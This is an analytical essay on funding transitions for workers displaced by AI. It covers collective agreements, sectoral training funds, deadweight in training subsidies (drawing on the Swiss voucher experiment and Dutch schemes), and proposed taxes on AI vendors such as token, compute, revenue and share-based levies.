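Unions and employers have begun to negotiate over AI, but they have agreed on little money for people it displaces. The Dutch labour ministry's *Cao-afspraken 2025* includes AI among new topics in collective agreements, though a clause on AI may require an employer only to consult its staff. Before its 2026 talks with the film studios, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA floated a "Tilly tax", named after an AI-generated performer. A studio would pay into a union fund if it used a synthetic performer instead of an actor.

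A 2025 contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts includes money from a technology charge. Since the early 1960s, shipping companies there have paid a royalty on each ton of cargo that arrives in containers, because containers need far fewer people to unload. According to the dockworkers' union, its members will now receive all the proceeds. The charge raises more money as the technology spreads, whereas a payroll levy raises less. But the money goes only to people who still work on the docks. Eligible workers received an average of $15,500 each in 2011, by the employers' count.

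No union appears to have a contract under which an AI vendor pays into a fund for the workers its product displaces. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation support the nonprofit RAISE US voluntarily, so workers can't claim a fixed share of the companies' sales.

### When AI crosses industries

An AI service that can handle customer support for an insurer can do similar work for a bank or a phone company. If all three cut their support staff, the insurance industry's fund has few good options within its own industry. Cedefop found that Dutch funds concentrate on their own industries and do little for people who need to move to another. The American sector-based programmes that raised earnings chose industries that were hiring, while an insurance fund serves an industry that may be shrinking.

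Industry boundaries also make it hard to collect from those who gain. An AI vendor belongs to the software industry, so even if it pays into a sectoral fund, its money goes to software workers. If an insurer uses an outside call centre, call centre workers who are dismissed may not be covered by the insurance industry's agreement.

A fund for one industry can run out of money quickly. Suppose an insurance industry employs 50,000 people on €30,000 a year and pays 0.5% of wages into its fund, which therefore collects €7.5 million a year. If AI displaces 5,000 of these workers, a year's income comes to €1,500 for each of them, and the smaller payroll then reduces the fund's income by a tenth. Demand can rise just as suddenly without AI. When the pandemic reached Sweden in spring 2020, applications to TRR, a Swedish job security council, doubled, according to Eurofound's *Job security councils*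 (2022).

Pooling money across industries can help with this. Suppose the insurance fund joins with industries that employ another 450,000 people at the same pay and charge the same rate, and that 4,500 of those workers lose their jobs. The joint fund collects €75 million and has about €7,900 for each of the 9,500 displaced workers, five times what the insurance fund could have provided alone. But the other industries could have given their own displaced workers €15,000 each, so they have a reason to refuse unless they join before anyone knows where AI will cut the most jobs.

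Pooling can't solve the problem if AI affects every industry equally. If 10% of all 500,000 workers lose their jobs, the joint fund again has only €1,500 for each worker who lost a job. It would then need a higher contribution, large reserves or public money.

Existing funds can also cooperate without merging. Inapp gives the example of a protocol that the Italian region of Lombardy signed with the training funds in July 2025 to expand courses and employment services there. Inapp also warns that regional programmes and the funds overlap while money is limited. Better coordination could free some money, though probably not enough to raise the €75 per employee by much.

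Workers without a collective agreement need another route. A Dutch extension reaches firms that never joined the employers' association, but only in industries that have an agreement to extend. In Sweden, Kammarkollegiet runs a public version of the job security councils for workers without an agreement. They can get advice and apply for the state study grant, but they don't get the negotiated top-up. For the worker on SEK 30,000 a month, that means SEK 2,700 less each month while she studies.

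## How much training is additional and who takes it up

Levies, accounts and sectoral funds all pay for some training that would have happened without them. How much depends largely on who uses them, and people who have just lost a job are not the typical users.

### The cost of one additional trainee

Suppose a scheme pays c for each of n trainees, and a share d of them would have taken the course anyway. The scheme spends n × c, but only n × (1 − d) of the trainees are additional, so each of those costs:

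c ÷ (1 − d)

The cost per additional course depends on deadweight, the share of subsidised training that people would have taken anyway. With the average Dutch STAP grant of about €900, each additional course costs €1,800 at 50% deadweight, about €2,430 at 63% and €9,000 at 90%. A ten-point rise in deadweight adds about €160 to that cost if it starts from 20%, but €4,500 if it starts from 80%.

Not every additional trainee finds work because of the course. If a course raises a person's chance of working by 10 percentage points, it takes ten additional trainees to put one more person in work, which costs €18,000 at 50% deadweight. That figure may be too low because of displacement, which occurs when a policy's gains in one place cause losses in another. *International Evidence Review on Co-funding for Training* (Marsden and Dickinson, 2013), a study for the British government, distinguishes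 this from deadweight. If a retrained support worker gets a job that another applicant would have got, her course was additional but employment is no higher.

### Ways of measuring deadweight

Nobody can observe what a trainee would have done without the money, so researchers have to estimate it from her own account or from what similar people did.

Asking a trainee whether she would have taken the course without the grant is cheap but unreliable. After a good course, she may forget that she hesitated over the price, or she may credit the grant out of gratitude. She may also have intended to train anyway, but without the grant she might never have got round to it.

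Another method is to follow people who applied for a grant and didn't get one, as researchers did with STAP and the Swedish study grant. If half the rejected applicants take the course anyway, deadweight is about 50%. But this method can overstate the grant's effect, because some rejected applicants may put off the course in the hope of getting a grant in the next round, when they might have paid for it at once if there had been no scheme.

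Eligibility thresholds, such as the payroll limit in Quebec's training law, also allow a comparison between firms just above and just below the threshold. The result applies mainly to firms near the threshold. It can mislead if another rule takes effect at the same payroll level, or if firms hold down their payroll to stay below the limit.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because chance decides who gets the money. In a Swiss experiment with vouchers, people who had paid for their own courses earned 6.8% more the next year than people of the same sex, age and nationality who hadn't trained. The gap fell to 1.5% once the researchers allowed for education, earlier pay and other differences. Among people who trained because chance had given them a voucher, the estimated effect on earnings was slightly below zero, though very imprecise. But experiments are usually too short and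 too small for employers and course providers to react.

### The Swiss voucher experiment

In January 2006, the Swiss Federal Statistical Office posted training vouchers to 2,437 people aged 20 to 60, chosen at random from its labour force survey. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs (a franc was worth about a US dollar). Recipients could spend them on any course that began by July. Messer and Wolter (2009), in *Money Matters*, compared the recipients with about 14,000 people in the same survey who got no voucher. Neither group knew about the experiment.

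Only 18.4% of recipients used their voucher. At the next survey, 40.3% of all recipients had taken a fee-paying course in the past year, compared with 33.8% of people without vouchers. For every 100 recipients, Messer and Wolter attribute 6.5 used vouchers to extra training and 10 to training that would have happened anyway. They therefore put deadweight, the share of used vouchers that went to training people would have taken anyway, at 60.5%. Their figures add up to 16.5 used vouchers per 100 recipients, slightly below the actual 18.4. Using 18.4 would put deadweight at about 65%.

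The table breaks down their estimate by education and applies each rate to a €900 subsidy.

| Highest education | Vouchers used per 100 people | Additional trainees per 100 people | Deadweight | Cost per additional trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory school | 9.8 | 6.1 | 38% | €1,440 |
| Upper secondary | 15.3 | 6.6 | 57% | €2,080 |
| All tertiary | 23.2 | 5.5 | 76% | €3,800 |
| University | 21.4 | 1.8 | 91% | €10,470 |
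| Everyone | 16.5 | 6.5 | 60.5% | €2,280 |

Some of these groups are small, and the pattern doesn't hold throughout. People whose highest qualification was the Matura, the academic school-leaving certificate, had the lowest deadweight, at 29%.

The smallest vouchers raised participation by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero, while the middle ones raised it by 6.4 points and the largest by 7.5. Messer and Wolter conclude that low-value vouchers produce only deadweight, but their evidence is too weak to show that. If the 2.7-point estimate is right and everyone spent the full value of their voucher, the small vouchers cost about CHF 930 per additional trainee, compared with CHF 2,460 for the middle ones and CHF 4,340 for the largest. Small vouchers may be a cheap way to persuade a few people to take a short course, but they won't cover retraining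 for a new occupation.

Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, followed 1,422 voucher recipients and 9,099 other people into 2007. On average, the recipients earned no more than the others and were no more likely to have a job. The courses averaged 42 hours, so a large effect would have been surprising.

The experiment could also have missed a worthwhile pay rise. Schwerdt and colleagues could rule out, with 90% confidence, an average pay rise of more than 1% across all recipients. But the voucher had led only about 11% of recipients to take a course at their own expense, and any gain had to come from them. Their pay could have risen by about 9% without the researchers detecting it.

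The second study also suggests that deadweight may have been well below 60%. Among people still in the survey in 2007, recipients were 12 percentage points more likely than others to have taken a fee-paying course in 2006, nearly twice the difference in the first study. However, the samples aren't the same, because many people had dropped out by then.

The two studies differ on who trained because of a voucher. Graduates were the least likely to do so in the first study, but in the second the likelihood rose with education. This may be partly because the second study counted courses that people paid for themselves, so a graduate who added one to her employer's training would count as having trained because of the voucher. In both studies, the least educated people used the fewest vouchers, though they may have had the most to gain. The estimated effect on pay was positive for people with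 vocational training, though not quite statistically significant, and negative for people with tertiary education.

Employers may have paid for less training. The share of people whose only training came from their employer was 2.8 percentage points lower among voucher recipients. In the 2011 version of the study, the researchers thought this was mostly because people had added a course of their own, since recipients were about as likely as others to have had at least one employer-paid course. But the published version, *The impact of an adult education voucher program* (Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues, 2012), concludes that the vouchers appear to crowd out training that firms finance. A permanent scheme could have a larger effect, because employers would know about it when they set their training budgets.

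### Geneva, Upper Austria and the Netherlands

The Swiss canton of Geneva offers residents an annual training cheque. The OECD's *Participation in Individual Learning Schemes and outcomes* cites a survey from the winter of 2005–06 in which 86% of users had intended to train before they heard about the cheque. Most of the others, about 9% of all users, said it had motivated them. If deadweight (the share of users who would have trained anyway) were 91%, a €900 subsidy would cost €10,000 per additional trainee. But some of the 86% would probably have given up when they saw the price, so the true rate should be lower.

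Upper Austria refunds part of the price of a training course, and national auditors found that 63% of users would have trained without the refund. People can apply only after finishing the course, so the scheme excludes anyone who can't find the money to pay for it first.

During the pandemic, the Dutch programme "NL leert door" (roughly, "the Netherlands keeps learning") subsidised training offered by partnerships of employers' associations, unions and training funds. The partnerships had to cover at least 20% of the cost. In *Maatwerk in scholing en ontwikkeling*, Van Kesteren, Vervliet and colleagues (2024) asked about 3,200 participants how much they or their employers would have paid if the subsidy had been smaller.

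| Activity | Average subsidy | Would have gone ahead with no subsidy | Share of subsidy that added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course | €270 | 39% | 51% |
| Long course | €1,250 | 25% | 39% |
| Short guidance towards another job | €500 | 27% | 37% |
| Career advice | €700 | 8% | 25% |
| Long guidance towards another job | €1,000 | 14% | 23% |

Van Kesteren and colleagues report the last column as deadweight, but it also includes the excess when a subsidy was larger than necessary. Suppose the subsidy for a course is €1,000 and a worker would have paid up to €600 herself. She wouldn't have trained without help, so she is an additional trainee, but €400 would have been enough. The last column counts the other €600 as waste. The right input for the formula is the third column, where an additional trainee on a long course costs about €1,670.

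Both columns are rough estimates. Only one in ten people invited took part in the survey, and workers had to guess what their employers would have paid. They also answered after the course, when a good experience may have made them more willing to pay, which would overstate deadweight. The survey left out other possible funders, which understates deadweight, since about a tenth of participants expected that they could have used another subsidy.

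Participants thought their employers would be much more willing to pay for courses than for guidance. That makes sense, because guidance can help staff leave, and employers don't want to lose them. Public money therefore seems to add most when it helps people leave, which is also the help displaced workers need. Workers with little schooling were underrepresented on the courses but made active use of the guidance.

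*Bijlage 1 bij Kamerbrief “Slim investeren in LLO”*, an annex to a Dutch government letter on lifelong learning, adds that a larger share of the training the programme subsidised was additional among people without a basic qualification than among people with more education. It also cites the national audit office's estimate for STAP, which is 60% rather than 50%.

Subsidies paid to employers have the same problem, and money may not be the main influence on what employers do. Marsden and Dickinson examined tax breaks, grants and levies that route public money through employers in several countries. They concluded that take-up and completion depend more on institutional and personal factors, such as whether managers believe training works, than on financial incentives.

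### Who trains

Across the 31 countries in the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, an average of 40% of adults had done some job-related learning in the previous year, according to *New OECD research on trends in adult learning* (2025), a summary by NALA, Ireland's adult literacy agency. The OECD's *Who is missing out?* finds the widest participation gaps between people with high and low skills, education and income. Participation also falls with age, from 51% among people aged 25 to 34 to 26% among those aged 55 to 65. It was only 28% among people whose parents both left school before finishing upper secondary education. Migrants took part slightly less than people born in the country (39% against 44%), and men and women took part equally.

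Some of these gaps have narrowed since the early 2010s, but largely because well-educated and well-paid people train less than they used to.

European figures that include learning unrelated to work are more encouraging. In 2025, 13.7% of EU adults had taken part in education or training in the previous four weeks, up from 10.1% in 2015, according to The Brussels Times' *Adult learning in EU climbs sharply but rural areas still lag behind* (2026). The rate ranged from 5.2% in Greece to 38.2% in Sweden. It fell in only three countries, including France, where it dropped 3.1 percentage points over a decade in which the country spent billions on individual learning accounts. The accounts don't guarantee that more people train, though participation might have fallen further without them.

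Temporary, part-time and self-employed workers find it harder to get training than permanent full-time staff, although more of them are willing to train, the OECD reported in 2019. They are also easy to dismiss, so many could need a new occupation without having had an employer willing to invest in them. Workers in small firms are at a disadvantage too. In Latvia, they and people on the lowest incomes face the most barriers, according to The Baltic Times' *Adult education in Latvia is becoming more accessible* (2025), and very few of the smallest Irish firms took part in one levy-funded scheme.

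The OECD warned in the same 2019 report that low motivation and practical barriers are a particular problem among people whose jobs are at high risk of automation. Sweden's study grant attracted fewer applicants from the occupations most exposed to AI. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* reports that in the 2023 survey, 66% of workers whose computer systems had changed in the past three years said their employer had paid for training to help them adapt. But an employer has good reason to train only the people who will use the new system, which leaves out the 100 support workers.

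### Time, lost pay, information and memories of school

About half of adults neither train nor want to, according to the 2023 survey. Nearly a quarter wanted to take a course but were prevented. Of these, 48% blamed lack of time because of work or family, 14% couldn't find a suitable course, and 13% blamed the cost. Cost was therefore the main obstacle for only about 3% of all adults, which helps explain why subsidies for course fees have so much deadweight.

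Displaced workers have more time and less money than people in work. In Australia, cost was a bigger obstacle to training for the unemployed than for other people. Deadweight may therefore be lower among displaced workers than in schemes open to everyone, but none of the studies above measured it separately for them.

Employees often lack time to train because they would not be paid for it. Austria used to pay employees about 55% of their net income while they took up to a year off to study. An evaluation found that the leave mostly helped people who were already doing well at work and had little effect on employment or wages. The OECD's *What can be done?* reports that Austria has since abolished the leave and is considering a replacement for low-skilled adults. France is more generous to low earners. Employees who earned less than twice the minimum wage receive their full average pay while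 they retrain if a public body approves their plan to change occupation.

Many people never hear about a subsidy, and others give up on the application. When Scotland sent out paper application packs for its learning accounts, only half came back as applications and a fifth led to an open account.

Bad experiences at school can also leave people unsure they can learn, and a voucher doesn't change that. Surveys of barriers probably miss many of these people, because someone has to want a course before she can say what kept her from taking it. This may be why highly educated adults report more barriers than people with little education.

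### What counselling adds

In experiments, advice has helped less than its supporters might expect, though in principle it should help people who don't know what to study or doubt that they can.

Half of the Swiss letters included the number of a free advice line. About 17% of the people who got the number used their voucher, compared with 20% of those who didn't get it, a difference that could be due to chance. People had to call the line themselves, so the experiment measured the effect of being offered advice rather than receiving it.

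Canada's learn$ave scheme, which ran from 2001 to 2008, used public money to top up low-income people's savings for education. Three of its ten sites chose participants at random. Enrolment in education was 6.6 percentage points higher in the basic version than in the control group, and 8.2 points higher among people who also received intensive counselling, mostly about money. Most of the effect therefore came from the savings offer, and counselling added little if anything. The increase was mainly in higher education, where programme completion rose by 5 to 6 points. Enrolment in short courses didn't rise. This suggests that a large, planned commitment can pay for training that people wouldn't otherwise begin, but people who have lost their wages can't spend years saving for a degree.

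An American experiment in the early 2000s tested how much freedom to give jobseekers with public training accounts. Under "structured choice", counsellors steered people towards particular courses and could vary the amount of money. "Guided choice" gave everyone a fixed amount but made counselling compulsory, and "maximum choice" left counselling optional. Results from 2006 showed no significant difference between the approaches in employment or earnings. Few people asked for counselling when it was optional. Compulsory counselling made people consider more options, but it delayed their training and put some off using the account. The experiment had no group without an account, so it couldn't measure whether the training was worthwhile.

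Neither an optional phone line nor a compulsory interview seems to work well. Sweden's job security councils fall between the two, offering early advice that isn't a condition of a grant. Nobody has tested their approach in a randomised trial, but the low deadweight of long guidance in the Dutch programme is a reason to try it.

### Why targeting can backfire

The obvious response to high deadweight is to pay only for people who would not otherwise train. In the Swiss experiment, vouchers for people with only compulsory schooling had deadweight of 38%, against about 60% overall. Checking who qualifies costs money, however. If the administration of each grant costs a, an additional trainee costs:

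(c + a) ÷ (1 − d)

If an open scheme spends €100 to administer each €900 grant and has 60% deadweight, each additional trainee costs €2,500. On cost alone, a scheme restricted to people with little schooling, with 38% deadweight, could spend up to €650 administering each €900 grant before its cost per additional trainee exceeded the open scheme's.

The greater danger is that the paperwork puts off people who would train only with help. If 1,000 people with only compulsory schooling received vouchers, about 98 would use them at the Swiss rates. Of these, 37 would have trained anyway and 61 would be additional. The 37 are already determined to train, so they will probably fill in a long form. If the form discourages half of the 61 and none of the 37, deadweight rises from 38% to 55%, and 30 people miss out on a course. Stigma could have a similar effect if people don't want to apply to a scheme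 for the "low-skilled", or fear that employers will think less of a course with that label.

Germany's training subsidies for employers show how complicated the rules can become. According to the OECD, the state covers all the course costs of firms with fewer than 10 employees but at most 15% for firms with more than 2,500. It also pays in full for low-skilled workers who are gaining a qualification, workers aged 45 or over and disabled workers. Firms receive more if they have a collective agreement, or if more than a fifth of their staff need retraining. Each rule directs money towards people or firms that might otherwise miss out, but together the rules give a small firm a lot to read before it books a course.

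Redundancy could also trigger a top-up to a learning account. It is a simpler test and wouldn't require the worker to describe herself as low-skilled, but it would include some well-paid people who could afford their own courses.

### When paying for the same course is no waste

Deadweight, or paying for training that people would have bought anyway, is a failure if a fund is meant to increase training, but not necessarily if it is meant to compensate people who lost their jobs to AI. If a dismissed support worker was going to spend €900 of her redundancy pay on a bookkeeping course and the fund pays instead, no extra training takes place, but she has €900 left for rent.

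The cost formula can take account of this. Let v be the value that a government places on each euro it saves a displaced worker, from 0 if it cares only about extra training to 1 if it thinks she should have the money in any case. The net cost of an additional trainee becomes:

c × (1 − d × v) ÷ (1 − d)

When v is 0, this is the original formula. When v is 1, the cost is €900 however many people would have trained anyway. At 63% deadweight and a v of 0.5, the cost is about €1,670, compared with €2,430 under the original formula.

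The argument depends on who would otherwise have paid for the course. If the worker would have paid, she keeps that money. If a new employer or another public fund would have paid, she gains nothing, and v should be 0 for her.

Even when the worker gains, a training voucher is poor compensation because it pays only those who train. At the Swiss rates, about 230 of every 1,000 people with tertiary education would receive compensation, but only 98 of every 1,000 with compulsory schooling. Cash would reach all of them, including the 60-year-old who wants to keep looking for the work she knows. If compensation is the aim, most of the money should be cash, and it matters little whether a dismissed worker would have bought her course anyway.

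Deadweight in subsidies to employers is still unjustified. If the insurer claims €900 for a course it would have bought anyway for a manager it is keeping, the money compensates nobody who lost a job and goes to the company that saved €2 million by dismissing the other 100.

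## Taxes and levies on AI vendors

Employers, taxpayers and, through lower pay, workers fund training levies, learning accounts and sectoral funds. A tax on AI vendors would add a new payer, but legislators first have to choose what to tax. Ramzanali lists 34 options, ten of which are taxes on AI companies and their products. Most of the others charge data centre operators, chip buyers, employers or wealthy investors. The five main tax bases in proposals aimed at vendors are tokens, computing power, revenue, unusually high profit and company shares.

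### Tokens

The vendor would add up the tokens it already counts for billing, file a return and pay.

The simplest tax on AI vendors charges a fixed amount per token. Tom Steyer proposed a "fraction of a cent" when he was running for governor of California, but Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* points out that he didn't say what fraction, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose a vendor sells a million tokens for $10, or a thousandth of a cent each. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to that purchase. To add 10%, the tax would have to be a ten-thousandth of a cent per token.

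Even a carefully chosen fixed tax becomes too large a share of the price when prices fall. The table compares a fixed tax of $1 per million tokens with a tax of 10% of the price.

| Price of a million tokens | Fixed tax | Fixed tax as a share of the price | Tax at 10% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | 10% | $1 |
| $1 | $1 | 100% | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | $1 | 1,000% | 1 cent |

Legislators could lower the fixed tax every time prices fell, but they would usually be late, and if they kept up perfectly, the result would be equivalent to a percentage tax. A fixed tax also takes the largest share of the price of the cheapest models, which may be the ones small firms use.

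The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. That figure probably describes the price of a given quality of answer, which falls as cheaper models catch up with older, expensive ones. A customer who always buys the newest model may see little of that fall. The average price customers pay can't have fallen that fast, because price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters cost Anthropic only about 5% of its second-quarter revenue.

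Vendors also decide what counts as a token. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains that the same prompt can produce different token counts at different companies. A company can also change its method over time. If one vendor's model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another's splits the same document into 1,300, the second vendor owes 30% more under a per-token tax. Either vendor could reduce its tax by designing tokens that hold more text. A tax on a percentage of the price removes this incentive, because a vendor that sells half as many tokens at twice the price owes the same amount.

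Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would tax "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey (2026)). Each unit holds about 10,000 characters of plain English. If the tax counts what the AI produces, a service that writes 100 customer replies a day, each of 1,000 characters, uses ten units a day. A 100-megabyte video clip uses 10,000 units, as many as the service uses in 1,000 days, even though the replies may have replaced a support worker and the clip may have been made as a hobby. Saving the clip in a more compact format would also cut the tax.

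Any tax on output quantity discourages long outputs. A token tax can also discourage careful answers, since a model may generate thousands of tokens working through a problem before giving a two-line answer.

### Computing power

A tax on computing power could be based on the hours that chips are in use, or on electricity use as a rough substitute. The data centre's operator, often a cloud company rather than the AI vendor, would file the return. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use. Wamhoff and colleagues note that some centres generate their own power, which no utility company meters. An operator could also avoid the tax by running the same models in another country, or reduce it by buying more efficient chips.

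Much of this tax on computing power would fall on research. OpenAI spends more than twice as much on research and development, including training new models, as on delivering its services. Vendors would owe tax on training long before the new model could replace any workers. The tax may make sense for a government that wants to slow AI development, but it is an odd way to charge vendors for lost jobs.

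Gordon and Patel, two tax researchers, complain that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers have decided what they want a tax to achieve (Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*). The right rate depends on that aim. The insurer saves €2 million a year after paying €1 million for AI, so a tax fully passed on in the price would have to reach 200% of the contract before the insurer was no better off than with its 100 support workers. At 3%, the insurer would still replace all 100, and the tax would raise money from the sale. A rate high enough to save the jobs would raise nothing from the insurer, because there would be no contract to tax.

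### Revenue from models

A revenue tax applies to what customers pay for AI services, and the vendor files the return. When a vendor bills by the token, a revenue tax is almost the same as a token tax set as a percentage of the price, but the two differ when the vendor gives its service away.

Representative Greg Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would charge AI vendors 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the token charge applies to the market value of every token a company processes, so it covers free use too. Suppose a vendor processes tokens worth $200 million but sells only half of them and gives the rest away. It would owe 2% of the $200 million, or $4 million, because 3% of its $100 million in revenue is only $3 million. The token charge is the higher of the two whenever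 the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. Someone would have to estimate a market price for the free tokens, and vendors would probably dispute it.

*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed measuring tokens and computing power together so that companies couldn't manipulate the count. The bill instead uses revenue, not computing power, as the second measure. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, the congressman gave the same reason for including revenue, saying that vendors might quickly change the definition of a token.

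A tax on AI revenue also has loopholes. A company that sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month could attribute only $5 of the price to AI, and owe 15 cents in tax instead of 90. It could also sell AI at a low price to a company in the same group, although Casar's bill counts some of these sales. And if a deployer runs an open-weight model itself, no vendor earns revenue from that use. The bill then taxes the deployer, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This closes a gap, but it requires officials to decide why jobs disappeared, which investigators already found hard when the cause was foreign trade.

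A revenue tax can also tax the same service twice. Under a 3% tax, a developer that sells tokens to a software company for €100 owes €3. If the software company uses them in a support service that it sells to the insurer for €200, it owes another €6. The total is €9, while a developer that sold the same service directly for €200 would owe €6. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid this by taxing only sales to consumers, but that would exempt the insurer's purchase. A credit would be better for funding transitions. The software company would subtract the €3 already paid from its €6, as businesses do with value-added tax, and the insurer's purchase would still be taxed.

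### Profit above a normal return

This base starts with profit and subtracts the return that investors would have needed anyway. If a vendor has invested €1 billion and a normal return is 10%, the first €100 million of profit is free of tax. With a profit of €250 million and a tax rate of 20%, it owes:

20% × (€250m − 10% × €1,000m) = €30m

The vendor would report this tax with its corporation tax return. The tax falls almost entirely on economic rent (profit above a normal return), so it gives the vendor little reason to sell less. The vendor can still avoid it by paying large licence fees to an affiliate in a low-tax country, and it will argue for a higher "normal" return because AI is risky.

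That argument has some merit, because a tax that makes no allowance for failures can discourage people from trying. Suppose five companies invest €1 billion each, four fail and lose everything, and the fifth makes a profit of €5 billion. Together they have gained €1 billion, and a 20% tax on the winner's profit takes that entire gain. Letting companies set past losses against later profits doesn't help, since the four failed companies have no later profits.

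For now, a tax on profits would raise nothing from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are operating at a loss. Kelly's bill includes a tax on AI firms' "excess profits", and its initial revenue would depend on whether the definition of an AI firm covered Nvidia and the big cloud companies.

### Company shares

A company can pay a tax in shares even while it is losing money. If it has 100 million shares and issues another 100 million to a public fund, the fund owns half the company and the earlier shareholders' stake is worth half as much.

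Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would do this once, to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the legal scholars who developed the idea say they want both revenue and a public voice inside the largest AI firms. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at around $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $1,000 for every American.

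That comes to $350 billion a year, enough to pay for 5.1 million transitions at $68,500 each. But most of the dividend would go to people who have not lost a job. The estimate is also uncertain. Valuing half of these companies at $7 trillion puts their total value at $14 trillion, more than nine times Anthropic's value when it went public, and much of that value is a forecast. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments, and sales on that scale could push the price down.

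The bill has rules to stop companies from moving their legal homes abroad to escape it, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The effect on later investors is harder to prevent. Once they have seen a government take half of one industry, they may pay less for shares in a new one, even if the government promises to do this only once.

### The proposals

Two bills and three looser suggestions would raise money specifically for workers or for sharing AI's gains more widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes adding 10% to token charges and saving the money. Sal Khan, founder of the online education nonprofit Khan Academy, argued in The New York Times in December 2025 that companies benefiting from automation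 should give 1% of their profits to retraining.

| Proposal | Charge | Timing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and excess profits | $30 billion from the Treasury at the start, repaid later | Higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs, small businesses |
| Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | Rates rise when unemployment passes 5% | Public jobs; up to 20% for training |
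| Amodei | 3% of model revenue | No trigger | Redistribution, in a form he left open |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | Collect now, decide on spending later | Displaced workers |
| Khan | 1% of profits, given voluntarily | Every year | Retraining |

Kelly introduced his bill on 24 September 2026. His earlier plan left open whether AI firms would pay a tax, but the bill proposes three taxes. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council that includes experts from unions and universities. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the bill had no co-sponsors and that Kelly's office did not immediately give a revenue estimate. The advertising tax may be the most dependable of the three, since large advertising platforms already make profits, but it has the weakest connection to lost jobs.

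The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks. Over that period, a worker who earned $50,000 a year and would otherwise have received half her pay would get $18,750 instead of $12,500. The first $30 billion could pay that extra $6,250 to 4.8 million people claiming for the full 26 weeks, if the fund spent nothing on its other programmes. Workers could benefit without taking a course or finding a new employer, so the higher payments would reach the insurer's support workers better than most training funds would.

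Casar's bill would require each public job it funds to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Casar would also fund some training, but he compares relying on it alone during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". He has a point, because training can't help if no employer is hiring.

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. Ro Khanna joined as a third co-sponsor two weeks later. The bill's tax rates depend on a measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work. This measure is usually slightly above the headline rate, which was 4.1% in October 2026, so the lowest tax rates would probably apply today.

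None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses unless a member reintroduces it.

Other politicians have proposed similar taxes. Senator Brian Schatz drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue with rates that rise with size or income (Kumaresan (2026), *AI Tax Coming?*). Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow wants to tax commercial AI use to pay for apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

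### How far the money would go

Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. A 3% tax would raise about $3.2 billion a year, if it covered all their sales worldwide and didn't reduce them. The total would be higher if the tax also covered AI services sold by Google, Microsoft and others, and lower if it applied only to sales to American customers.

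The table compares the proposals with the $68,500 cost of a whole transition and the $17,250 cost of the hypothetical package of longer benefits, wage insurance and a course.

| Source of money | Raised in a year | Whole transitions | $17,250 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the two vendors' revenue | $3.2 billion | 47,000 | 188,000 |
| 10% of the two vendors' revenue | $10.8 billion | 158,000 | 626,000 |
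| Khan's 1% of profits, by his estimate | $10 billion | 146,000 | 580,000 |

Khan bases his figure on the profits of about a dozen of the world's largest corporations, which he puts at more than $1 trillion a year. Little of that profit comes from selling AI models, and contributions to his fund would be voluntary. The fund would be large for a training scheme, enough to pay for about 1.7 million courses at $6,000 each, but it would cover the whole cost of a transition for only 146,000 people.

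A 3% tax would raise more in a year than the roughly $2.5 billion needed to provide the $17,250 package for every job cut that American employers blamed on AI between January and November 2026. If a million workers were displaced, the same tax would pay for fewer than one package in five. Covering those workers' whole loss of $68.5 billion would take 63% of the two vendors' revenue, which no vendor could pay without a large price rise.

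Casar's public jobs cost more per person. If each costs $60,000 a year in wages and benefits, and a fifth of the $3.2 billion goes to training, the rest would pay for about 43,000 jobs.

Reforming existing taxes may raise more than the 3% tax. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, 23 times what the 3% tax would raise. Some of that tax is only deferred, because the companies deduct the cost of equipment early. Patel and Gordon would rather reform how capital in general is taxed, and they warn that a tax on AI alone "would likely do far less than its supporters hope", according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*.

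### Objections and replies

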